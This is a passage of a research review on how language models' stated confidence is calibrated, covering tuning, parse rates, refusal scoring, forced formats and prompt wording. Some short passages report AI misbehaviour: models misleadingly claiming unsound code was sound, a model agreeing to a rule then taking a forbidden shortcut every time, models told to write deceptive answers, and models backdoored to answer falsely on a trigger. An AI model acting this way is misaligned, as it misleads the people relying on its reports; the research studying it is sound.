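*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, July 2026) reported that tuning had no consistent effect on calibration. The models sorted 500 commands to a voice assistant into 60 categories, such as setting an alarm or playing music. Among eight pairs of base and tuned models, calibration error (ECE) was higher after tuning in five and lower in three. A five-to-three split could easily arise by chance if tuning had no effect, but two of the improvements were large. The study measured confidence by the probability of the words in the model's reply, so its results are not direct evidence about stated confidence.

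Three of the eight pairs also appear in Proskurina and colleagues' study, which allows a direct comparison of ECE for token probabilities.

| Model | MMLU, probability compared across options | Voice commands, probability of the written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.396 → 0.329 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.044 → 0.213 | 0.173 → 0.066 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.012 → 0.223 | 0.171 → 0.249 |

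For Llama and Qwen, tuning made calibration worse on MMLU and better on the voice commands. Both studies used the same released models, so the training recipe can't explain this reversal. The cause must be the task or how the researchers calculated confidence.

A likely cause of the different results is how confidence was calculated. On MMLU, the researchers compared the probabilities of a fixed set of options. In the voice-command test, the models wrote a category name freely, and a base model might have spread its probability over other ways of continuing the text. This would make its confidence too low even when it had identified the right category. Overconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than the error rate, which was 0.312 for the base Llama model, so at least 0.084 of that model's ECE of 0.396 came from underconfidence. Tuning teaches a model to reply with only the category name,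 which would raise the probability of the correct format and could improve calibration without improving the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Ganesh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Results for stated confidence conflict partly because studies score different answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues score every option, three quarters of which are wrong, so a general rise in confidence nearly always increases ECE. Proskurina and colleagues score only the chosen answer, which is usually right, so the same rise can correct underconfidence. Both studies found, however, that Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence on MMLU was worse calibrated after tuning.

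The training recipe still affects how much confidence rises. On CommonsenseQA, with the same questions and prompt, tuning raised stated confidence by about 44 percentage points in Llama and Mistral but only 12 in Qwen. The base models also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the recipe. Leng and colleagues changed only the reward, which moved Llama's ECE on CommonsenseQA between 0.046 and 0.222.

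In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) also compared training methods under controlled conditions, using mathematics problems. The best method depended on when the confidence was needed. Distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own attempts, gave the most useful confidence before reasoning began. Training on worked examples gave the best signal for deciding when to stop reasoning, and reinforcement learning gave the most reliable confidence for choosing among finished solutions.

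Tuning can also raise confidence on tasks that it never covered. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that models became overconfident in languages with little text, even when the tuning data contained none of those languages and accuracy in them did not improve. The underlying confidence signal may survive tuning. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a pattern of internal activity associated with confidence in base models could still raise or lower the stated confidence of their tuned versions.

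## What happens when a model does not answer the confidence question as asked?

When a model is asked for a percentage and gives something else, researchers have to decide how to score the reply. Their choice can change a model's calibration score by more than the difference between two models' scores, so a ranking may partly reflect how well each model followed the format.

Models sometimes answer in words when the prompt asks for a number. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), which tested models that interpret images, some models replied with phrases like "somewhat confident" despite an instruction to give only the number, and the researchers left those replies out of the confidence analysis. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026), one small model never gave a confidence value that the software could read. A model can also refuse to answer, write "N/A", or run out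 of tokens in a long reply before it gives its confidence.

Other failures leave a number that software can read but that may be misleading. If a model switches from percentages to a scale of 0 to 1, a reply of "1" could mean 1% or complete certainty. A model can also state a confidence level for a non-answer. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), a Mistral model trained to state its confidence replied "unknown" or something similar to 34.5% of the questions in one test.

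### How one model's parse rate varied

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured the parse rate, which is the share of replies with a usable confidence value, separately for each model, dataset and prompt. They tested open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of five datasets. They varied the wording of the question but always used the same follow-up message to request confidence, which asked for only a decimal between 0 and 1. The table shows the parse rates for Mistral 7B.

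| Dataset | Plain paraphrase | Instruction first | Three worked examples | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.002 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.988 |
| MNLI (inference) | 0.046 | 0.346 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.006 | 0.366 | 0.866 | 0.994 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.206 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.424 | 0.996 | 0.286 | 0.952 |

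On SST-2, Mistral gave a usable number in one of 500 replies to the plain paraphrase, but in at least 470 replies to each of the other three prompts. Karmakar and Chatterjee include a result in their calibration averages only if the parse rate, the share of replies with a usable number, is at least 0.80. Mistral fell below this threshold on every dataset with the plain paraphrase, but met it in 12 of the 15 other combinations of prompt and dataset.

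The average of the 20 parse rates is 0.66, which is misleading because eight of the rates are 0.424 or lower and the other 12 are 0.866 or higher. An operator who saw only the average would expect to lose about a third of the confidence values with any prompt, but would lose either most or few of them.

The plain paraphrase may have failed because Mistral kept following an earlier instruction when the next message asked for a number. On the two science and exam datasets, it was the only one of the four prompts that told the model to answer with only a letter. The audit did not test this explanation. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the parse rate from 0.002 to 0.324 on SST-2 and from 0.206 to 0.776 on ARC-Challenge, but the rate stayed below 0.80 on all five datasets.

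Parse rates can also affect a calibration result by determining which prompts count towards it. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.2 3B's overconfidence gap was 0.60 when it was asked for a decimal and 0.32 when it was asked for a percentage. But the first figure is an average over three prompts, while the second comes from the only prompt that passed the 0.80 parse-rate threshold, so the apparent improvement may come partly from the change in prompts.

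A model with a high parse rate can still give inaccurate confidence scores. Gemma 3 4B passed the parse-rate threshold on all three of the MMLU-Pro prompts in this comparison, but it had the largest overconfidence gap of the five main models, 0.78.

The share of usable replies can vary between studies for larger models too. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a usable answer to all 200 questions on *ConfidenceBench* in each of three runs, but software could not read 22.3% of its replies in *AMEL* (2026), a study of yes-or-no judgements.

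Sometimes the error comes from the software that extracts the answer. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge, a program that looked for the answer at the start of each reply measured their average accuracy at 14.2%, compared with 79.6% for the other prompts. Searching the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer" raised the figure to 75.5%. If the models had stated 90% confidence, the first program would have increased their measured overconfidence from about 15 to 76 percentage points.

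### Which replies go missing

Leaving out unusable replies can skew the results, because those replies are rarely a random sample. On *ConfidenceBench*, most refusals were on the word-lookup questions, usually because a model declined to reproduce copyrighted text. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), unusable reports became more common the more the researchers disturbed a model's internal activity.

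In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) show how much the missing replies can matter. They asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts whether a child reported to a welfare hotline will be reported again. The code was supposed to estimate the risk if nobody intervened, but some children in the records had received help that lowered their risk. Sound code has to account for this, for example by learning only from cases where nobody intervened.

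The researchers then asked each model how confident it was that its choice of records avoided the problem. They asked once for a percentage and once for a grade from "Very confident" to "Not at all confident". In both versions, the model could reply "N/A" if its code made no attempt to avoid the problem.

The models replied "N/A" to 424 of the 1,260 percentage questions. In 331 of these cases, they chose a confidence grade when asked to answer in words. In four cases, a model gave a percentage but replied only "N/A" when asked for a grade. The two questions also explained the "N/A" option differently, so the difference in replies may not be due to the choice between numbers and words. Some models may have treated "Not at all confident" as equivalent to "N/A", since 36 replies gave both.

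Models replied "N/A" to the percentage question much more often when their code used an unsound method. Among the responses whose code could be classified, they gave this reply for 306 of the 410 with an unsound method, but for only 104 of the 830 with a sound one. Excluding the "N/A" replies would remove most of the failures and raise the apparent success rate from 67% to 87%. "N/A" was also a reasonable reply for most of the unsound code, because that code did not address the problem.

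Other work confirms that the response format matters. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a score from 0 to 100, a verbal grade and an option to pass. Correlations among the three ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Even when its stated confidence was 90 or higher, the model passed 26.8% of the time if given the option.

### How to score a refusal

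ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal on *ConfidenceBench* as a randomly chosen answer with 25% confidence. A refusal therefore has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, the same as random guessing. The reason for this rule is that leaving refusals out would favour models that refuse the hardest questions. The rule reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, as an invented example shows.

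Two models receive the same 100 questions. Each answers the same 80 with 90% confidence and gets 72 right, so its Brier score on those 80 is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. The first model refuses the other 20. The second answers them with 40% confidence and gets 8 right, so its score on those 20 is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4², or 0.24. Over all 100 questions, the second model scores 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.12.

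If we leave out the refusals, the first model scores 0.09. Under the *ConfidenceBench* rule, it scores 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.1875, or about 0.11. Either way, it beats the second model, even though the second model is perfectly calibrated and gets 80 questions right. The first model gets 72 right, or 77 with the five correct guesses expected under the rule.

The second model loses because a random guess is easier to predict than its own answers. A random guess is wrong 75% of the time, while an answer with a 40% chance of being right is wrong 60% of the time, so its outcome is less certain. If a calibrated model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected Brier score is $p(1-p)$, which is above the random guess's 0.1875 whenever $p$ is between 25% and 75%. A model could therefore improve its score by refusing every question in that range, even though the Brier score rewards honest confidence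 in the answers it does give.

Other studies use different rules. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) treats a reply without a valid answer and confidence as a wrong answer with 100% confidence. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* sets unreadable confidence to zero, which costs nothing if the answer also counts as wrong. Applying each rule to the 20 refusals gives very different results for the first model:

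| Treatment of the 20 refusals | First model's Brier score | Second model's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with 0% confidence | 0.072 | 0.120 |
| Left out | 0.090 | 0.120 |
| Random answer, with 25% confidence | 0.110 | 0.120 |
| Wrong, with 100% confidence | 0.272 | 0.120 |

The second model comes out ahead only under the harshest rule, which treats a refusal as the worst possible error. No single rule is right for every purpose, because the harm from a refusal depends on what happens next. If a person takes over, the refusal takes up that person's time. Reporting the share of questions each model answered and comparing the models on the questions both answered is more informative. In the example, the models tie at 0.09 on those 80 questions.

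The choice of rule also affects real results. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the questions on *ConfidenceBench* and has a published Brier score of 0.133. The results table counts only the answered questions, so it is unclear whether the score includes the refusals. If it does, the model scored about 0.12 on the questions it answered. If it doesn't, applying the rule would raise the score to about 0.14.

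Researchers can also calculate how much the missing replies could change the average confidence. If a share $r$ of replies contains usable confidence values with an average of $c$, the average over all replies must lie between $rc$ and $rc + (1-r)$. For example, if 80% of replies are usable and their average is 90%, the range is 72% to 92%. *AMEL* applies the same idea to its yes-or-no judgements, filling in the missing ones first to strengthen the result as much as possible and then to weaken it as much as possible. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared three ways of handling unreadable verdicts and found that the choice changed a model's error rate by at most 6 percentage points, and by less than 2 points for five of its seven models.

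### Forcing a model to give a number

Software can prevent missing values by forcing the reply into a fixed format. Constrained decoding, for example, blocks any token that would break the format. This guarantees a number, but it may be meaningless.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested 13 models on questions with no answer. One type of question asked how people had reacted to a social media post, but gave only the number of likes and replies, without the text of any reply. The models answered in ordinary prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required a definite value in every field. The table shows how often five of the models invented a reaction.

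| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction in prose, but always did when a form required one. Haiku avoided this by refusing to fill in the form all 40 times, and Opus refused 39 of 53 times. A program would record these honest refusals as format errors. Allowing the answer "insufficient evidence" worked for GPT-5.5 and mostly for Opus, but each of the nine open models still invented a reaction at least 60% of the time.

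In a second test, Usman asked GPT-5.5 about customer calls that nobody had transcribed. When the model had to choose the customer's mood from a list, it invented one in all 20 replies. It never invented a quotation, because the quotation field accepted free text and the model could write that none was available. Usman did not ask for confidence values, but a required number, like a required category, leaves no room for a caveat.

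*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a model that runs on users' own devices. Forcing a format made the model's stated confidence easy to read but no more informative. That confidence averaged 98.8% with the forced format and about 99% when the model wrote freely, and its AUROC on factual questions was 0.471, slightly worse than chance.

Asking a model for its confidence as a verbal category instead of a percentage can also make its answers less accurate. When Cacioli did this with small open models, their accuracy on the trivia questions collapsed.

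### Do models know when they have broken an instruction?

A model that ignores the requested format might still recognise its mistake. Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, tested this with requests that a program can check, such as writing a summary without using certain words. Four small models rated from 0 to 9 how likely it was that their replies followed the instruction. The AUROC of these ratings was between 0.50 and 0.53, so they were almost useless for finding the failures.

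For one model, Llama 2 7B, the researchers also had GPT-4 grade the quality of the writing. The table shows the model's average confidence that it had followed the instruction.

| | Good writing | Poor writing |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction | 7.53 | 7.00 |
| Broke the instruction | 7.42 | 6.64 |

Good writing raised confidence by 0.53 or 0.78 points, while following the instruction raised it by only 0.11 or 0.36. The model was more confident in a well-written reply that broke the instruction than in a poorly written one that followed it. Heo and colleagues report margins of error of 0.33 to 0.63 for the average confidence scores, so the smaller differences, such as 0.11, may be due to chance. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

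Newer models vary a lot in how accurately they describe their own work. Zhang and Coston checked whether models claimed to have estimated the intended risk when their code did not. Across child-welfare, healthcare and employment tasks whose prompts explained how people would use the predictions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote unsound code 120 times and made a misleading claim in about half of those cases. GPT-5 Nano wrote unsound code 219 times and made a misleading claim in about 11% of those cases. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score in Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw test, so being good at judging answers doesn't guarantee an accurate account of whether code does what it should. Five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, wrote unsound code only five times in 1,350 attempts, too few to show how well they recognise such errors.

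The direction of the error also depends on the task. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), agents running on Opus checked whether code met a set of requirements. When they disagreed with an objective check, they were too lenient 29 times and too strict 11 times. Models that reviewed their own document formatting in *What to Format and How* (2026) were instead too strict and found violations in correct work. Their corrections left the results unchanged or slightly worse, whereas repeating failed software commands slightly improved results for some models.

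Training a model to follow a rule doesn't necessarily teach it to state the rule. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model trained to avoid certain ingredients when writing about dishes. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but its score for listing the restrictions when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Its reports about individual ingredients were still more accurate than predictions from its internal activity, so it had retained some information about its behaviour.

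Models sometimes reply that they can't comply, but a scoring program counts the reply as an ordinary failure. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a task that forbids a particular letter. About 90% of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro were refusals that used the forbidden letter while explaining that the task was not feasible. For Claude Opus 4.6, only one of 189 failures was a refusal, but in 32 the model broke the rule by restating it, in a note such as "I avoided the letter j".

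A model's promise to follow an instruction is weaker evidence than its judgement of finished work. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told models to open files one at a time and not to use a batch command. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed all ten times, then used a shortcut every time. When Shin removed the tools that allowed the shortcut, compliance across the tested models rose from 0% to 75%. The models could therefore often follow the instruction, but their agreement was a poor guide to whether they would.

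## Does a model that follows instructions closely report its own estimate or what the prompt suggests?

A model that follows instructions closely usually reports a mix of its own estimate and what the prompt suggests. It gives a usable number when a prompt asks for one, but it also tends to obey a prompt that tells it to sound cautious or certain. How much the prompt changes the number depends on the model and on exactly what the prompt asks.

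### Level, spread and order

A prompt can raise or lower all of a model's stated confidence numbers, stretch or squeeze the distances between them, or change which answers get the higher numbers. Only a change in order affects AUROC. The table shows an invented model with two right answers and two wrong ones.

| Effect of the prompt | Right answers | Wrong answers | Overconfidence gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
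| None | 90%, 80% | 85%, 65% | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Lowers everything by 20 points | 70%, 60% | 65%, 45% | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Doubles the spread | 100%, 80% | 90%, 50% | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Changes the order | 90%, 85% | 80%, 65% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Pushes everything to the top | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Lowering every number by 20 points makes the model look much better calibrated but doesn't help an operator find its wrong answers. Raising the numbers can harm discrimination, as the last row shows, because they can't go above 100%, so answers that had different values end up tied. Conversely, if a model gives 100% to everything, a prompt that lowers the numbers may reveal differences that the ceiling had hidden.

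### Telling a model to be cautious

*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested five prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, all now outdated. The ordinary prompt asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The "cautious" prompt added that the model was making important decisions and should avoid giving wrong answers with high confidence. The "very cautious" prompt also told it to give low confidence on almost all answers. The "confident" prompt warned against giving right answers with low confidence, and the "very confident" prompt also told the model to give high confidence on almost all answers.

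The table shows how each prompt changed GPT-3.5's average confidence on seven datasets, compared with the ordinary prompt.

| Prompt | Average change (points) | Range over the datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | −19.7 | −26.0 to −14.7 |
| Cautious | −0.8 | −1.6 to 0.0 |
| Confident | −1.1 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Very confident | +1.9 | −0.7 to +5.4 |

The warning about important decisions made almost no difference, and its "confident" version slightly lowered confidence on every dataset. Nearly all the change came from the sentence telling the model to give low numbers. The model seems to have been following that instruction more than reassessing its answers. The "very confident" prompt probably had little effect because the numbers were already high. On an object-counting task, GPT-3.5 gave 100% confidence to answers that were right only half the time.

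The order of the answers by confidence changed too, at least on that task. AUROC had been about 0.50 because almost every answer had the same confidence, and the "very cautious" prompt raised it by 29%. However, the model answered the questions again under each prompt, so some of the answers may have changed as well as their confidence scores.

Zhou and colleagues report average shifts only for GPT-3.5. For Llama 3, their charts show confidence rising gradually from the most cautious prompt to the most confident one.

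Their method uses all five prompts on each question and combines the replies into one score:

$$c = \mu \times \kappa \times \frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the five confidence values, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\kappa$ is the share of the five replies that give the most common answer. Suppose the confidence values are 60%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 100%, and four of the five answers agree. The average is 85% and the standard deviation is 14 points, so the score is 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.86, or about 58%. If a model gives the same answer and the same confidence for every prompt, its score equals that confidence.

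The table compares one ordinary prompt with the combined score when the models reasoned step by step.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.298 → 0.127 | 0.562 → 0.751 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.111 → 0.079 | 0.581 → 0.770 |
| GPT-4 | 0.107 → 0.072 | 0.655 → 0.811 |

Much of the gain in discrimination may come from asking the model five times. On five of the datasets, GPT-3.5's AUROC was 0.564 with one prompt, 0.730 when the researchers repeated the same prompt and measured agreement, and 0.754 with the five different prompts. For Llama 3, the figures were 0.565, 0.652 and 0.745, so varying the prompts accounted for about half of its improvement.

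The formula can also lower confidence too far, because none of its corrections can raise the average. Without step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3's ECE on business ethics questions rose from 0.150 to 0.265. The method's rule for choosing among the five answers reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64.9% to 61.4%. Taking the most common answer instead raised accuracy to 66.8% with almost the same ECE.

### Giving the model a personality

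A prompt can change a model's confidence without mentioning confidence. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) told five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to act as people with particular personalities while judging how well documents matched search queries. The "neurotic" persona, who often felt anxious and worried about problems, was less confident in both its wrong and its right judgements. Psychologists have found a similar link between neuroticism and low confidence in people, so the models may have lowered their confidence to fit the persona.

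A persona for someone disorganised and relaxed about plans had the best overall confidence score. That score is the harmonic mean of the average confidence in right answers and one minus the average confidence in wrong answers. A model that gives the same confidence $c$ to everything scores $2c(1-c)$, which is 0.095 at 95% and 0.42 at 70%. A persona can therefore improve the score a great deal just by lowering the confidence given to every answer. The personas also changed the judgements themselves, and an uncooperative, sceptical persona agreed with human judges more often than the default did.

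### Asking about truth or about firmness

"How confident are you?" can mean "How likely is this to be true?" or "How firmly would you defend it?" In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked three open models both questions about each answer. They call the reply to the first question "belief" and the reply to the second "commitment". The models chose from ten categories, which the researchers converted to values from 0.05 to 0.95.

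The researchers also told the models to write a false answer that would appear honest. A second version of the instruction added maximum certainty and the highest confidence the model could justify. The table gives averages over three test sets for the answers that a separate monitoring model classed as deceptive. The arrows show the effect of asking for maximum certainty.

| Model | Belief | Commitment |
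|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.07 → 0.06 | 0.43 → 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.47 → 0.64 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.45 → 0.63 |

Commitment rose by 0.33 in Qwen, almost twice as much as in the other two models. Belief barely changed, although it was well below its maximum.

The models could have reported low belief because the prompt had asked for a false answer. Asad and colleagues checked this by showing the answers to the same model in a new conversation, without the original instruction. On a set of ethical dilemmas, Qwen and GPT-OSS still gave a belief of about 0.05. On the other two sets, belief usually rose, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27. The instruction therefore explains part of the low belief on those two sets, but the models rated the claims as unlikely even without it.

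A request for persuasive writing can also raise belief. The researchers asked for a factually correct answer in the most persuasive style possible, then measured the change in belief for answers that were deceptive both with and without this request. Qwen's belief rose by 0.07 on one test set and 0.12 on another, while GLM's rose by less than 0.01 on both. An operator who changes the style of a system's replies may therefore also change its confidence, depending on the model.

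The truth question was also better at detecting deceptive answers that no prompt had asked for. For Qwen, low belief detected them with an AUROC of 0.88 and 0.86 on the two test sets, compared with 0.73 and 0.72 for low commitment. But training can change belief even where a prompt does not. Other researchers had trained Gemma and Qwen models to answer falsely whenever a female name appeared, and average belief in those false answers was 0.84 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.

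### Round numbers and unfamiliar scales

The choice of scale also affects the result. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked models to rate their confidence in whole numbers on various scales, each running from no confidence to certainty. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each of the six main models used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers made up at least 78% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 in 68% of its replies, but only 79% of those answers were right.

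The researchers converted every reply to a value between 0 and 1 and calculated the M-ratio, which is meant to measure how well confidence reflects the available evidence after allowing for task performance. The table gives averages across general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions.

| Model | M-ratio, 0–20 scale | M-ratio, 0–100 scale | M-ratio, 60–100 scale | Replies well outside a 3–38 scale |
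|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 8.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 12.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 14.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 21.2% |

All six models and an older Llama model did better on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale. A 0–5 scale was worse than both, probably because it has too few steps.

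The advantage of the 0–20 scale is less certain than its consistency suggests. Dai and Wang calculate the M-ratio by dividing confidence into high and low at a cut-off such as 0.9. Only 10 is above that cut-off on a 0–10 scale, but both 19 and 20 are above it on the 0–20 scale. The scale therefore changes which replies count as high confidence, even if the model's assessment stays the same. AUROC would be a better test because it needs no cut-off.

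A model that keeps giving its usual numbers on a 60–100 scale can misreport its confidence. On that scale, 90% confidence corresponds to 96, which is nine tenths of the way from 60 to 100. If the model replies 90 instead, the converted value is only (90 − 60) / 40, or 75%. In the experiment, replies stayed bunched near the top of the scale, and every model's M-ratio fell. Even on a scale from 3 to 38, most replies were multiples of five.

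Asking for accuracy had much less effect than asking for high or low numbers. When Dai and Wang told GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster, its M-ratio barely changed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, asking for final-layer probabilities also had no significant effect, although praise did. This is probably because a model can follow an instruction to give low numbers without using any information about its answers, but needs that information to follow an instruction to be accurate.

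### Rewording the question

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo families. It measured how much a model's stated confidence varied when the prompt was reworded but the meaning of the model's answer stayed the same. The standard deviation averaged 1.4 percentage points when the request for an answer was reworded, and 8.7 points when the request for confidence was reworded.

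Some of the confidence requests changed the range of numbers or replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and others asked the model to choose from 13 phrases such as "Likely" and "Highly Likely". The researchers then assigned a number to each phrase, with "Almost certain" counting as 95%. If a model says 100% in one version and "Almost certain" in another, its score differs by 5 points even if its assessment hasn't changed. Larger models were steadier across these versions, while those with up to 32 billion parameters had more trouble, especially when choosing a phrase from a lettered list.

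Some cases are more extreme than the averages. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers to ten versions of the prompt, but stated 100% confidence after five and 0% after the other five. The question wrongly gave titanium's atomic number as its atomic weight, which may have contributed to the inconsistency.

A model that replies 95% to everything is perfectly steady, so steady confidence is not always a good sign. Xia and colleagues therefore also measured how much confidence changed when a model gave an answer with a different meaning to the same question. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the average was about 0.06 for stated confidence and 0.23 for P(True), which uses the probability of the token "true". GPT-4o's confidence varied more than average when the researchers reworded the request for an answer, but it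 also changed more when the answer changed (0.11), and its AUROC was better (0.70, against an average of about 0.63).

More recent models can be fairly consistent when the change in wording is small. *Look It Up* (2025) compared replies to two similar requests for a number between 0 and 1 on 100 questions, and reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the two sets of replies for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. However, the correlations would have been the same if one wording had made every number 0.1 higher, and an operator with a fixed threshold would then have accepted more answers.

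### When the comparison with token probabilities reverses

Token-probability confidence also depends on the prompt, so changing the prompt can change whether it or stated confidence looks better, even when the answers are the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets. They calculated the probability of each answer's tokens after different prompts, keeping the answer, its stated confidence and its mark as right or wrong fixed. The AUROC of stated confidence therefore stayed at 0.702.

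| Text before the answer | Mean token-probability confidence | AUROC of token-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question with a request for a short answer only | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| Original prompt, which also asked for confidence | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than token probabilities did when the researchers used the question alone, but worse when they used the original prompt. The better measure changed in eight of the 20 combinations, by a margin too large to attribute to chance.

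Most of the difference came from the instruction to give a short answer. A chat model would normally reply to a bare question with a full sentence, so it probably gives a bare name a low probability even when the name is right. The instruction raised AUROC by 0.060 for Mistral 7B and by 0.225 for Qwen2.5 7B. Also asking for a probability changed the overall level of the answers' token probabilities but barely changed how the answers ranked.

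ECE does not show the change in confidence level. The average ECE of the token probabilities was 0.309 with the question alone and 0.308 with the original prompt, but the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations with the question alone and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. Which prompt gave the better ECE depended on how accurate the model was.

The effect also occurred in a large model, Qwen2.5 72B, where it was greater than the average for the five main models. It mostly disappeared when the models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, except in Qwen3.5 9B, where the shift in ECE was still 0.34 on science questions and 0.15 on general knowledge. Studies that compare stated confidence with token probabilities therefore need to report the full prompt for both.

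Kim and Kang also inserted different answers into the model's reply and let it write only the probability. Their results show that stated confidence can depend more on familiar phrasing than on correctness. The model rated a correct answer 11 points higher in the dataset's standard form than under the first alternative name listed for it. It rated correct answers only 6 points higher on average than plausible wrong ones, and in 46% of pairs it gave both the same probability.

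### Do better instruction-followers judge themselves better?

Developers commonly measure instruction-following with IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. IFBench is a newer test of the same kind. No published study appears to compare models' scores on either test with their calibration, so any link between instruction-following and calibration has to be inferred from other evidence.

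The best evidence is in Dai and Wang's results. When a model is given a scale from 3 to 38, a reply well outside it is a failure to follow an instruction. Ranking the six models from fewest such replies to most gives the same order as ranking them from highest AUROC to lowest on the ordinary 0–100 scale. GPT-5.2 had the fewest out-of-range replies and the highest AUROC (0.88), while Qwen3 30B had the most replies out of range and the lowest AUROC (0.74). If the two measures were unrelated, the orders would match only once in 720 times. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the match, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was third in accuracy but fifth on both measures. Still, there are only six models, four of them from two families, and some other ability, such as handling numbers, could account for both results.

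A model can follow the requested format and still report its confidence inaccurately. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models mostly gave a few high confidence values on science questions, regardless of whether their answers were right. OpenAI's open gpt-oss reasoning models did slightly better on the harder tests.

A single IFEval score is also a weak measure of how reliably a model follows instructions. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested models on ten related versions of each instruction and counted a success only if the model followed all ten. Scores fell by 23% to 62%. The most reliable model dropped from 92.1% to 71.0%, and the least reliable from 58.0% to 22.2%.

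Even with a better measure, the link could be positive or negative. A model that follows instructions closely should be better at using an unfamiliar scale, but it may also be easier to push towards high or low numbers. A comparison across models would therefore need both a neutral prompt and one that asks for caution, because a model with a high instruction-following score could show good discrimination under the neutral prompt and a large shift in its estimates under the cautious one.

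## Where does the stated number come from inside the model?

A prompt can change a model's stated confidence without changing its answer, so the number must depend on more than how likely the answer is to be right. Researchers who can download a model can measure and alter the calculations that produce the number. Their results suggest that models often contain better information about their accuracy than they report.

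### Activations, probes and steering

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 62 of them in Google's Gemma 3 27B. After each layer, the model represents the token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones.

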